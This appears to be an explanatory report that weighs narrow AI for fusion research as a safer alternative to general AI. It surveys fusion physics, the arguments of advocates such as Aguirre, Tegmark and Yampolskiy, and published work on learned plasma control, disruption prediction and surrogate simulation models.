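# Using narrow AI to speed up fusion research as a safer path than general AI

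## What the proposal says and the background it needs

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the sun, and physicists have tried since the 1950s to build power stations that run on it. Several AI researchers propose working on scientific problems like this with narrow AI, meaning systems built and trained for one task or domain, instead of building general systems that could do any intellectual work. They expect this approach to keep most of the benefit of AI and avoid much of the danger.

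### Fusion, and why it is hard

Most fusion projects aim to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. When they merge, they form helium and release a neutron. The helium and the neutron carry off 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, about four million times what burning one carbon atom releases. Deuterium occurs in all water. Tritium is radioactive, with half of it decaying in about twelve years, and almost none occurs naturally, so a power station would have to breed its own from lithium.

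Both nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other. They merge only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be over 100 million degrees Celsius, according to Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025). At that temperature the electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, which no solid vessel can hold.

There are two main ways around this. Magnetic confinement relies on charged particles spiralling along magnetic field lines. A tokamak, the most common design, bends those lines into a ring so that the particles circulate without touching the wall. In laser confinement, lasers heat the outside of a fuel capsule a few millimetres across. The outer layer blasts away, and the recoil crushes the rest so hard that it burns before it can fly apart. Private companies are also trying variants. David Kirtley, who runs the fusion company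 Helion, described one in OpenAI's *Fusion Energy* (2023), a recorded conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Helion's machines fire two plasmas into each other, squeeze them with a magnetic field and draw electricity directly from the plasma as it pushes back against the field. The cycle takes about two and a half milliseconds.

In every design the plasma has to make heat faster than it loses it. The helium nuclei do the heating, since they are charged, stay in the plasma and pass their energy on. The neutrons have no charge and fly out to the wall. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei in a cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The helium then supplies heat at the rate (n²/4)·⟨σv⟩·E, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei merge at a given temperature and E is the helium's share of the energy, 3.5 million electronvolts. The plasma contains 3nT of heat, with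 the temperature T in energy units, and loses it at the rate 3nT/τ. Here τ is the confinement time: how quickly the plasma would cool if the heating stopped, which is a different thing from how long the experiment lasts. Setting the heating at least equal to the loss gives

n·T·τ ≥ 12·T² / (⟨σv⟩·E)

Physicists call the left-hand side the triple product. The right-hand side depends only on temperature and is lowest near 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 160 million degrees, where it is roughly 3×10²¹ keV·s/m³. At that temperature, a tokamak plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would need to hold its heat for about two seconds. Laser-compressed fuel is around a hundred billion times denser, so it needs to hold its heat for only a tiny fraction of a billionth of a second.

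A second measure is energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. The Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, reached 0.67 in 1997, with 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5, and later shots reached gains above 4. These figures don't count the energy used to run the machine, which for the 2022 shot included about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce the laser light. Forecasts in this field also deserve some suspicion. At the OpenAI event, Altman summed up Helion's plan as net electricity from fusion "next year", but Helion had not achieved this by the end of 2024.

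Physicists have understood the nuclear reaction for decades, but the plasma is harder. According to Google DeepMind (2026), much of its physics is poorly understood, and reactors are so expensive that most researchers run their experiments at about ten leading facilities worldwide. AI could therefore help by getting more out of each experiment or by replacing some experiments with reliable predictions.

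### Narrow AI, general systems and agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI trained for one task or a small set of tasks, which needs retraining before it can do anything else. His standard examples are programs that play chess or recognise images. He also defines it in terms of predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess.

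A general system can do a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones in use. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general. Their basic training consists of one task, predicting text, which leads some people to call them narrow. Aguirre disagrees, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that a system trained to do it becomes general. Whether a system is narrow therefore depends on what it can do, and training a scientific model to predict only one thing does not guarantee that it will stay narrow.

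Systems also differ in whether they act. Many only provide information, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent takes actions itself towards a goal. Aguirre treats autonomy as a spectrum, and the less an agent depends on a person's input or oversight, the more autonomous it is.

He then combines the distinctions into three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which he calls capability elsewhere in the essay. He uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts. *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on alternatives, sorts other systems by which of the three they have.

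| High in | Example in Aguirre's essay |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality only | A small language model |
| Capability only | AlphaGo, the Go-playing program |
| Generality and capability | A passive "oracle" that answers questions |
| All three | AGI, with no example as of March 2025 |

The other two pairs have less clear examples. Aguirre writes of "narrow superhuman agents" that beat everyone at Go, chess and poker. These seem to combine autonomy and capability, although the chapter lists AlphaGo under capability alone. The closest case he mentions for autonomy plus generality is agents that plan and act across simplified simulated worlds. Aguirre says the categories are points on a continuum, and two careful readers could classify the same system differently.

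Tool AI is his term for systems that lack the full triple combination and stay under human direction. The category includes narrow AI as well as general systems of roughly human ability and systems that combine several AI components with ordinary software in ways people can monitor. These tools can still do harm. *Keep the Future Human* compares a tool with a chainsaw and an uncontrolled system with a pet tiger, and warns that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risk and need major efforts to manage.

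Fusion software belongs in more than one row of the table. A program that warns operators of a coming disruption, the sudden loss of confinement that can damage a tokamak, leaves the decision to people. A program that adjusts the magnets by itself is an agent, though it controls only one machine, and it has two of the three properties in Aguirre's scheme. Advocates of narrow AI for fusion need to defend this kind of program too, because plasma moves too fast for a person to approve each command.

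### The five claims

As an argument about safety, the proposal needs all of the following to be true:

1. Fusion power is worth having, and worth having soon.
2. Narrow AI tools can bring it closer.
3. Such tools carry less risk of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.
4. The tools stay controllable in practice, and nobody turns them or their results to harmful ends.
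5. Pursuing them reduces the building of general systems.

The least disputed of these claims is that fusion is worth having, though its supporters tend to oversell it. Google DeepMind describes fusion as clean, abundant energy without long-lived radioactive waste. Kirtley was more exact in his conversation with Altman. He said that fusion produces neutrons and X-rays that need shielding, that the neutrons leave some radioactive material behind, and that a plant has to store tritium, a radioactive gas, with care. He also pointed to a safety advantage over existing nuclear power. A fission reactor holds about two years' worth of fuel in its core, while a fusion machine receives a puff of gas at a time, and closing the valve ends the reaction.

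It is harder to establish that cheap fusion power would arrive "soon". Kirtley's target of a cent per kilowatt-hour or less would change a great deal if met, but it is a founder's target for a machine that did not yet exist. He also put the world's fossil-fuel generating capacity at about 4,000 gigawatts. Helion aims to build a gigawatt a day, and even at that rate, replacing this capacity would take about eleven years once the factories reached full output. An AI tool that brought the first working plant forward by three years would be useful, but it would not bring cheap fusion power to most of the world three years earlier unless the factories were also ready earlier.

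Loss of control and misuse appear as separate claims because ruling out the first doesn't rule out the second. A plasma model that can only do exactly what its operator asks is under control, but it may still help an operator with bad intentions. Fusion raises a similar concern because its physics and neutrons are also relevant to nuclear weapons. At the OpenAI event, Kirtley had started discussing proliferation when Altman interrupted with a question about ordinary safety. Later, short of time, Altman said he would skip the subject.

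The proposal depends most on its claim about general systems but argues for that claim least. If narrow tools sped up fusion and remained safe but didn't change how many general systems the large companies build, governments would still have good reason to fund them as energy research, but the tools would not have made AI any safer. They could even lead to more general systems. When Kirtley asked Altman what very cheap electricity would make possible, Altman answered "A lot of flops", meaning computation, the main input to general AI. Microsoft had already agreed to buy power from a plant that Helion planned to build in 2028.

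### Who argues for it

Hardly anyone makes the case for fusion in particular. The main advocates argue for narrow or tool AI across science and technology, with fusion as one of many applications, often unnamed. Aguirre comes closest in his March 2025 essay, where he writes that to do better nuclear physics "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because the world already has nuclear physicists and can give them better tools. Fusion's open problems lie mostly in plasma physics and engineering, but the same argument applies because the field already has experts, and they lack speed, data and machine time.

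Aguirre concedes that his route is slower, so cures and inventions that AGI might have produced would arrive later. *Keep the Future Human* calls this "a real cost". He accepts the delay because humanity can still build AGI once it knows how to do so safely, whereas a catastrophe would leave no chance to try again. The argument is strong if the danger from AGI is substantial and the delay lasts years or a few decades. It is weaker for someone who thinks that the danger is very low or that the delay will cause a great many deaths.

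Max Tegmark made a similar case at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. He is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and which Aguirre helped to found. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* reported, and said that tool AI could cure diseases, improve safety and help with climate change. He did not mention fusion. His technical plan is odd for an argument against powerful AI, because even a narrow tool would probably have to be built by an AI that is not narrow. People would write the specification for a tool, and a powerful but untrusted AI would build it and supply a mathematical proof that it met the specification. People would then need only to check the proof, which is far easier than finding one.

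Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds the strictest version. The Foresight Institute's summary of his 2024 podcast episode, *The Case for Narrow AI*, describes him as optimistic about narrow AI in fields from politics to longevity and health. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he called for an end to training on all available data and for models that each do one job. His example was protein folding: "It folds proteins. That's all it does." He said a person then uses the tool to solve problems and cure diseases.

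In the same interview, Yampolskiy distinguished between tools whose edge cases engineers can list and test, such as one that schedules flights, and systems capable of "novel science, novel physics". He asked how anyone could guarantee that what such a system invents will be harmless. He was talking about highly capable general systems, but his test concerns what a system produces, and a fusion model that found a new way of confining plasma would also be doing novel physics. By his reasoning, the easiest fusion tools to defend are those that predict and optimise within known conditions, which may not be the most helpful ones.

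The fullest popular statement of the proposal is *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The essay calls for a strategic shift from general intelligence to powerful narrow AI, and lists energy generation, transport, industry and medicine among the fields where specialised technology still has large untapped potential. It argues that specialised machines have built a world that would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century, even though cars cannot fly and aeroplanes are no use for shopping.

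That essay also acknowledges the limits most openly. A collection of narrow systems could not match a self-improving AGI, and building each one separately might cost more. Narrow AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Many narrow systems working together might even form something like an AGI. Aguirre is more comfortable with such combinations, provided the whole stays strictly controllable. The disagreement matters in practice because a fusion laboratory that linked its simulation, design and control models would be building such a combination.

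All four advocates combine their case for narrow AI tools with proposed limits on general AI: a ban, a moratorium, binding safety standards or caps on computation. They point to the tools to answer the objection that giving up AGI means giving up cures and clean energy. None of them argues that good tools would be enough to displace AGI.

### The promise on the other side

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is a prominent spokesman for that objection. He told Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that he and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to be the first company to build AGI, which they mainly wanted to use to solve scientific problems. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked for the best case if AGI arrives, Hassabis spoke of curing perhaps all diseases and helping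 to develop new energy sources, "whether that's fusion or optimal batteries". He added that if AI helps solve fusion, batteries and superconductors, energy should cost basically nothing, and desalination could then end water shortages.

In both interviews he used the word "help", which is more careful than the usual retelling, in which AGI simply delivers fusion. In February 2026, looking ten to fifteen years ahead, he told Fortune that AI would "maybe help with fusion, or solar, or optimal batteries". He did not say that fusion needs AGI, or how much sooner fusion would come with it.

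He does have a reason for thinking that general ability matters to science. He told Perrigo that his test for AGI is whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s, and he thought the AI of 2025 could not generate hypotheses of that kind. Tools that speed up existing methods may well be enough if fusion needs better control, faster simulation and cheaper machines, but they will not be enough if it needs an idea like general relativity.

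Hassabis's own record supports both sides. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a protein-structure program that worked without AGI and that the forum essay uses as its model of valuable narrow AI. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private fusion developer, to work on keeping plasma stable with AI. Google DeepMind is building general systems and fusion tools at the same time and doesn't treat them as alternatives.

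## How AI predicts and steers a fusion plasma

Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems agreed to work together on plasma stability, which is part of plasma control. Researchers have tested AI for plasma control on working tokamaks, and those tests are a direct check on the claim that narrow tools can bring fusion closer.

### The control loop

A tokamak plasma drifts, changes shape and develops instabilities within thousandths of a second, so a computer has to keep correcting it. Sensors measure the magnetic field around the plasma and, on well-equipped machines, its temperature, density and rotation. Software uses these readings to estimate the plasma's state, such as where its edge lies, and may also estimate the chance that an instability is about to start. A controller compares the estimated state with the operators' targets and computes new commands for the magnet coils, the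 heating or the gas valves. The sensors then measure how the plasma responds, and the loop repeats.

The control loop has to keep up with the changes it controls. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, distinguish three timescales. The plasma can move vertically into the wall within microseconds, its temperature and density change over milliseconds, and its equilibrium changes over about a second. They consider the fastest problem, holding the plasma in position, largely solved by conventional methods. Many open problems are in the millisecond range, which includes the instabilities that most often lead to disruptions.

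In conventional magnetic control, which involves no learning, engineers calculate in advance which coil currents should produce the plasma shape they want, then add simple feedback loops that each correct one quantity. This usually works well, but according to *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022), it takes substantial engineering effort whenever the target shape changes.

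### Learning a controller by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step the controller receives an observation of the plasma's state and the current targets. It responds with an action, such as a set of coil voltages, and the training program scores the result. The rule that turns observations into actions is called a policy, and here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximise the expected value of

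r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is slightly below one, so that later rewards count for less. Degrave's team used γ = 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which means that a reward ten milliseconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Many of these projects train two networks. A critic learns to predict the total future reward of an action, and an actor learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. Only the actor runs on the tokamak, so the critic can be much larger and slower.

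The reward has to compress several aims into one number. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, give a clear example from a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. They turn each error d, such as the distance between the actual and the desired plasma edge, into a score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + (d/c)²)

An error equal to the tolerance c scores 0.5, and an error a third as large scores 0.9. They then combine the scores into a weighted average:

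R = Σ wₖ·rₖ, with wₖ = exp(−5rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−5rⱼ)

The lowest score gets the most weight. If the plasma current scores 0.9 and the shape scores 0.3, the plain average is 0.6 but R is about 0.33. Improving the current further brings no gain, so the controller has to fix the shape. The team also added a bonus for moving the plasma off the inner wall, because a controller could otherwise earn a good reward without attempting that difficult step.

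An untrained controller would lose the plasma almost at once, and machine time is too scarce to let it fail millions of times. Researchers therefore train the controller in a simulator and then transfer the finished network to the machine. The transfer is the risky part because the network has learned only how the simulator behaves.

### Magnetic control on TCV

In the best-known demonstration, in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a single trained neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak with 19 control coils. The network received about 90 magnetic and current measurements and set the voltage of every coil 10,000 times a second, replacing a hierarchy of conventional controllers.

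The simulator calculated how the coil voltages moved and shaped the plasma, but did not model how heat travels through it. Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days. To prepare the network for the real machine, Degrave and colleagues added sensor noise and delays to the simulation and varied the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current profile from run to run. They also penalized the controller for entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The finished network had about 266,000 adjustable parameters and had to compute each output within 50 millionths of a second.

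In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network, which ran without further tuning. In the basic test, the team aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The same method produced a range of other shapes, including one proposed for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

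The researchers thought existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, but only after a great deal of engineering. The main benefit was therefore quicker, more flexible controller design, which helps physicists explore new shapes but does not by itself make a plasma produce more energy. Some quantities also settled slightly off target. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the same machine, still listed accuracy, steady errors and training time as drawbacks compared with conventional control, and reported improvements on all three.

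Other laboratories have since demonstrated learned magnetic control on four more tokamaks, which Adishchev and colleagues list as EAST, HL-3, EXL-50U and DIII-D (the largest tokamak in the United States). *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) is one of the resulting papers.

Their own controller has a harder task than holding a finished shape. It must take a small plasma that touches the wall, raise its current and density, and move it into a configuration where magnetic fields guide the exhaust away from the main plasma. So far it has run only in simulation. Across 1,024 test scenarios, it formed that configuration in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. In the third of scenarios with the highest current, the configuration lasted to the end in only 28%. The team suspects that no controller could reach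 many of the failed targets without extra heating. If so, the test also helps show the machine's limits, but only experiments can confirm this.

### Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D

A plasma can become unstable inside even when its shape is held steady. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect into separate loops called islands, which can grow until the plasma disrupts. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues tried to prevent these instabilities on DIII-D under conditions resembling ITER's main operating plan. In those conditions, a tearing instability often ends the experiment before anyone can suppress it.

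Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for this job, so the team trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments. The network takes in the plasma's condition and the planned control settings, and predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later. The team then used it as the simulator to train a second network, the controller. The controller receives five profiles, which describe how temperature, density, rotation, pressure and the twist of the magnetic field vary from the plasma's centre to its edge. It sets the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma.

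The reward is short enough to give in full:

R = β if T < k
R = k − T otherwise

Here β is the plasma pressure relative to the magnetic field and current, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, from 0 to 1, and k is a threshold that the researchers choose. If k is 0.5 and β is 2, a likelihood of 0.49 gives a reward of 2, while a likelihood of 0.51 gives −0.01. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure while keeping the likelihood of tearing just below the threshold.

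In a comparison discharge under conventional control, a tearing instability appeared after 2.6 seconds and the plasma disrupted half a second later. With the learned controller and a threshold of 0.5, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the main phase. A threshold of 0.7 also worked, but the plasma was closer to instability for much of the time.

The most cautious setting, 0.2, failed. The controller kept lowering the beam power to stay safe until it reached a minimum that the team had set separately and left out of its training. The prediction model flagged an approaching instability about 300 milliseconds in advance, but the controller could not reduce the power any further and the plasma disrupted. An added safety limit can therefore cause a failure if the controller has never trained with it.

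The record is encouraging but small. Before the controller took over, all but one of the session's discharges disrupted, and afterwards two did. However, the "before" group includes discharges in which tearing began before the controller started. Seo and colleagues discuss four AI-controlled discharges individually, and two of them disrupted, one after an unrelated loss of plasma current. They report that the controller lowered the likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of unstable cases drawn from past experiments, but that figure comes from the same prediction model used to train the controller. The real discharges that avoided disruption are stronger evidence, and the team calls the work a proof of concept.

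People shaped the controller throughout. SangKyeun Kim, one of the researchers, told Nuclear Engineering International that some of the changes the controller attempted were too rapid for the machine, so the team smoothed them. Egemen Kolemen, who led the research, told Princeton Engineering (2024) that the controller had learned from past experiments rather than physics-based models. This approach was practical on DIII-D, which has a long experimental record, but it is a handicap for any machine without one.

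### PACMAN and its safety limits

Most machine-learning tools for tokamaks have been stand-alone demonstrations (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning) to run many such tools within one system on the DIII-D tokamak. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes the design, and *Nuclear Fusion* published it in July 2026.

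PACMAN divides each cycle into four stages. An input stage collects the measurements and checks them for errors. Models then estimate or predict what the plasma is doing, controllers turn those results into commands, and an output stage checks the commands before passing them on. Models cannot exchange data with each other within a stage, and neither can controllers, so researchers can add a new model or controller without disturbing the rest, and could later run them all in parallel. Andy Rothstein told gHale that installing the first model took months and the second took a couple of days (*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, 2026).

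The team tested it in five experiments. Chen and colleagues compiled the timing for each.

| Task | What the system adjusts | Control cycle | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the plasma's pressure and an insulating layer inside it | Heating beams and microwaves | 50 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Avoid tearing instabilities | Aim of the microwave beams | Under 10 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts of energy at the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; it informs another controller | 2 ms | 0.2 ms |
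| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Heating beams | About 5 ms | 0.65 ms |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Heating beams, microwaves and gas | 20 ms | 15 ms |

Only the pressure experiment let a learned controller fully control the heating. In the tearing experiment, a neural network estimates the probability of an instability, and a simple rule uses that estimate to aim the microwave sources. Hiro Farre-Kaga, who led the project with Rothstein, said the model predicts a tearing instability about 200 milliseconds ahead. If the probability rises above 10%, one source turns to the place where the tear would form. Above 20%, a second source joins it, and so on. An engineer can read and change a rule like this, but the reasons for the network's estimate are much harder to inspect.

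The safety limits are ordinary software checks around the learned parts:

- If a measurement that a model needs is missing or faulty, the model does not run and its controller sends no command.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN carries out neither and alerts the operators.
- Fixed minimums and maximums apply to beam power, microwave power, gas valves, mirror angles and some coil currents, whatever the controllers request.
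- Lower-level control software has limits of its own and can reject a request.

Two of these checks respond to a problem by doing nothing, and Rothstein and colleagues warn that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. The plasma may need correcting before a failed sensor recovers. They suggest a planned shutdown sequence as a future default, which would be better for a machine that must avoid disruptions. They also say that PACMAN is unsuitable for events that develop in less than a millisecond, so it depends on faster conventional systems beneath it.

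People set the goals, choose which controllers run in each phase of the experiment, and adjust thresholds and other settings. Between discharges they can repair faulty sensors and retrain models. They cannot approve individual commands, because PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while Rothstein put the response time of a focused human operator at seconds. Human control of such a system therefore depends on what people decide beforehand and on automatic limits.

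The five experiments show that one framework can run very different controllers on a real tokamak. They provide less evidence about reliability, because the team leaves detailed results to separate papers.

### How fast the models have to be

Chen and colleagues say ITER's system for limiting disruption damage will probably need a cycle of about 15 milliseconds, with about 5 milliseconds available for the AI model. Even a correct prediction is useless if it arrives after the cycle has ended. They timed eleven models from DIII-D on the facility's real-time computers.

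The smallest model produced its output within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles on one ordinary processor core, compared with 28 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, a powerful AI chip. The single core was faster for every model it could run with up to about 185,000 parameters. AI chips are fast because they process many inputs at once, but a control loop supplies only one at a time. The largest model, with nearly eight million parameters, took about 2.7 milliseconds on the A100.

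Running several models together caused more timing problems. When all of them shared the A100, the fastest group missed 8.8% of its one-millisecond deadlines. Merging models that ran at the same rate into single programs eliminated the misses, but the fast group then took 823 microseconds, about four times the time allowed for predicting edge bursts. In another test, four unrelated programs ran on the same processor core as a plasma model, and the model missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving the control task priority solved the problem. These tests used random numbers as inputs, so they measured speed, not accuracy.

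Narrow AI has a clear speed advantage in the control loop, which issues commands every few milliseconds. Large language models have billions of parameters and usually serve users who can wait a second for a reply. They could help design a controller, but they are poorly suited to running the loop.

### False alarms and missed disruptions

When control fails, operators need a warning, and they need it much earlier if they plan to bring the plasma down gently than if they only plan to limit the damage. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, tested several prediction methods on more than 27,000 discharges from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT. They counted an alarm as useful only if it came at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption.

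They measured alarm quality with a score called F1. Let P be the share of alarms that are useful and D the share of disruptions detected in time. Then

F1 = 2·P·D / (P + D)

A perfect system scores 1. The best average scores were 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on C-Mod. The researchers set the alarm threshold so strictly that only about 1% of normal discharges in the calibration data would trigger a false alarm. A looser threshold would catch more disruptions but also cause more false alarms.

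The results also varied widely between training runs. The best method for DIII-D scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 in three runs that differed only in their random starting point. All three models were fairly good at ranking risky discharges above safe ones, but it was difficult to choose, from past data, the level of risk that should trigger the alarm. Good ranking alone is not enough because an operator has to fix that level in advance.

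Earlier alarms are not always better either. One method typically gave more than a second's warning when it was right, but its risk estimate also tended to rise early in discharges that never disrupted. On C-Mod, ranking improved when the researchers cut the required warning time to 10 milliseconds, which suggests that some disruptions there give little sign until just before they happen.

False alarms will matter more as disruptions become rarer. In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on EAST and tested it there on equal numbers of disruptive and normal discharges. It detected 91% of the disruptions and raised false alarms in 9% of the normal discharges. ITER has to keep its disruption rate below 1% at full power. Among 1,000 discharges with ten disruptions, a predictor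 with the same error rates would catch about nine disruptions and raise about 89 false alarms, so roughly ten alarms in eleven would be false. A power station would lose a lot of output if it shut down at every alarm, but operators who learned to ignore alarms would eventually miss a real disruption.

### From one machine to a power plant

Liu and colleagues also tested their predictor on J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak, without training it on any real disruptions there. It detected 79% of disruptions but raised false alarms in 56% of normal discharges. Adding simulated J-TEXT data to the training raised the false alarm rate to 73%. After the team adjusted the simulated signals to resemble real measurements, the false alarm rate fell to 45%, but the detection rate also fell, to 69%.

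The paper presents the final version of the predictor as an improvement because it classified 57% of discharges correctly, up from 50%. But 1,300 of the 1,596 test discharges were normal, so a system that never raised an alarm would have classified 81% correctly. That system would be useless, but the comparison shows how far the predictor is from practical use on a new machine.

Transferring a predictor to ITER will be harder. The earlier predictor moved from EAST, whose plasma ring has a radius of 1.85 metres, to the smaller J-TEXT, at 1.05 metres. ITER's radius will be about 6.2 metres, far outside the range covered by the training data. ITER will also have causes of disruption that barely occur in today's machines, such as effects of the heat from its own fusion reactions. Even a few disruptions could damage it irreversibly, so its operators cannot simply collect examples for a predictor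 to learn from.

Learned magnetic control is more likely to transfer to new machines. Degrave and colleagues argue that all present tokamaks obey the equations in their simulator and that future ones should too, so engineers could enter a new machine's coils, walls and sensors into the simulator and train a controller before the machine starts up. They don't promise that such a controller will avoid disruptions. For a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend adding a simpler backup controller or an automatic protection system.

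Tearing avoidance depends much more on the machine that supplied the data. Seo's team acknowledges that ITER and later reactors will have different sensors and controls from DIII-D, and that heating beams will have less influence over the plasma. ITER's main plan is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of outside heating for more than 300 seconds. Helium nuclei produced by fusion carry a fifth of the fusion energy and would add another 100 megawatts of heating. Outside heating, including the beams that the controller adjusts, would then supply only a third of the total.

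## How AI speeds up fusion simulation and design, and what it cannot speed up

Engineers preparing a machine like ITER have no past experiments on it to learn from, so they rely heavily on simulation, and accurate simulations are slow. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of fusion data, reports that a run can take weeks on a large supercomputer and many months for scientists who lack one. Many therefore use cruder approximations. Narrow AI could bring fusion closer by making the accurate calculations fast enough for everyday use.

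### How researchers make a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Much of the work in fusion concerns turbulence, the small eddies that carry heat from the plasma's centre to its edge and so shorten the confinement time. The most complete codes track particles through three dimensions of space and two of velocity. *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data* (Ho, Citrin and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes 10,000 processor-hours or more for a single location in the plasma. A simplified code, QuaLiKiz, takes about ten seconds, but a simulation of a whole experiment runs it so many times that simulating one second of plasma still takes a couple of days.

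To remove this bottleneck, van de Plassche, Citrin and colleagues (2019), in *Fast modelling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks*, replaced QuaLiKiz with neural networks. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose the nine inputs that matter most to turbulence, such as how steeply temperature and density fall from the centre outwards.
2. They ran QuaLiKiz for every combination of five to twelve values of each input. This came to about 300 million calculations and took 1.3 million processor-hours.
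3. They trained networks to predict the flows of heat and particles that QuaLiKiz had calculated.
4. They put the networks into two existing plasma simulators in place of QuaLiKiz.
5. They compared the results with simulations that used the original code.

The training needed some physics as well as data. Turbulence starts only when the temperature falls more steeply than a critical value, and beyond that point the heat flow climbs sharply. A standard network tends to smooth out this abrupt change. The team therefore penalised networks for predicting turbulence in stable plasma, and designed them so that the flows of heat and particles start at the same critical value. The usual measures of average error poorly predicted how well a network would work inside a simulator.

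For three plasmas from the Joint European Torus (JET), the final temperatures and densities differed from those of QuaLiKiz by roughly 1–15%. That figure measures only how well the networks copy the code. The error that matters to an engineer has two parts:

surrogate − plasma = (surrogate − code) + (code − plasma)

More training data can bring a surrogate model closer to the simulation it imitates, but it can't correct the simulation's own errors, so researchers also have to compare the surrogate's predictions with experiments. *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade* (2026) describes models that predict the exhaust of a British tokamak within milliseconds, but says real-time use would first require tests against real measurements. The models also don't yet vary how fast heat and particles leak across the magnetic field, a major uncertainty that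 the paper leaves to later versions.

### What the published speed-ups measure

Speed-up figures for surrogates vary widely. At a workshop hosted by ITER in April 2026, Tom Gibbs of Nvidia estimated gains between a thousand and a million times. Published results depend on which calculation the researchers timed. *GyroSwin* (Paischer, Galletti and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares a surrogate of the same name, built for the full five-dimensional turbulence calculation, with a conventional code called GKW.

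| Source | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| van de Plassche and colleagues | Whole plasma simulation, in two simulators, one of them built for speed | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Turbulence at one location, against QuaLiKiz | 10,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Whole plasma simulation with the same networks | 60 to 100 times |
| Paischer and colleagues | Full turbulence calculation with simplified electrons, against GKW | About 1,000 times |

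The results from Ho's team show how a huge gain in one part can shrink in the whole. Once turbulence took almost no time, the other physics modules became the bottleneck. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole simulation becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

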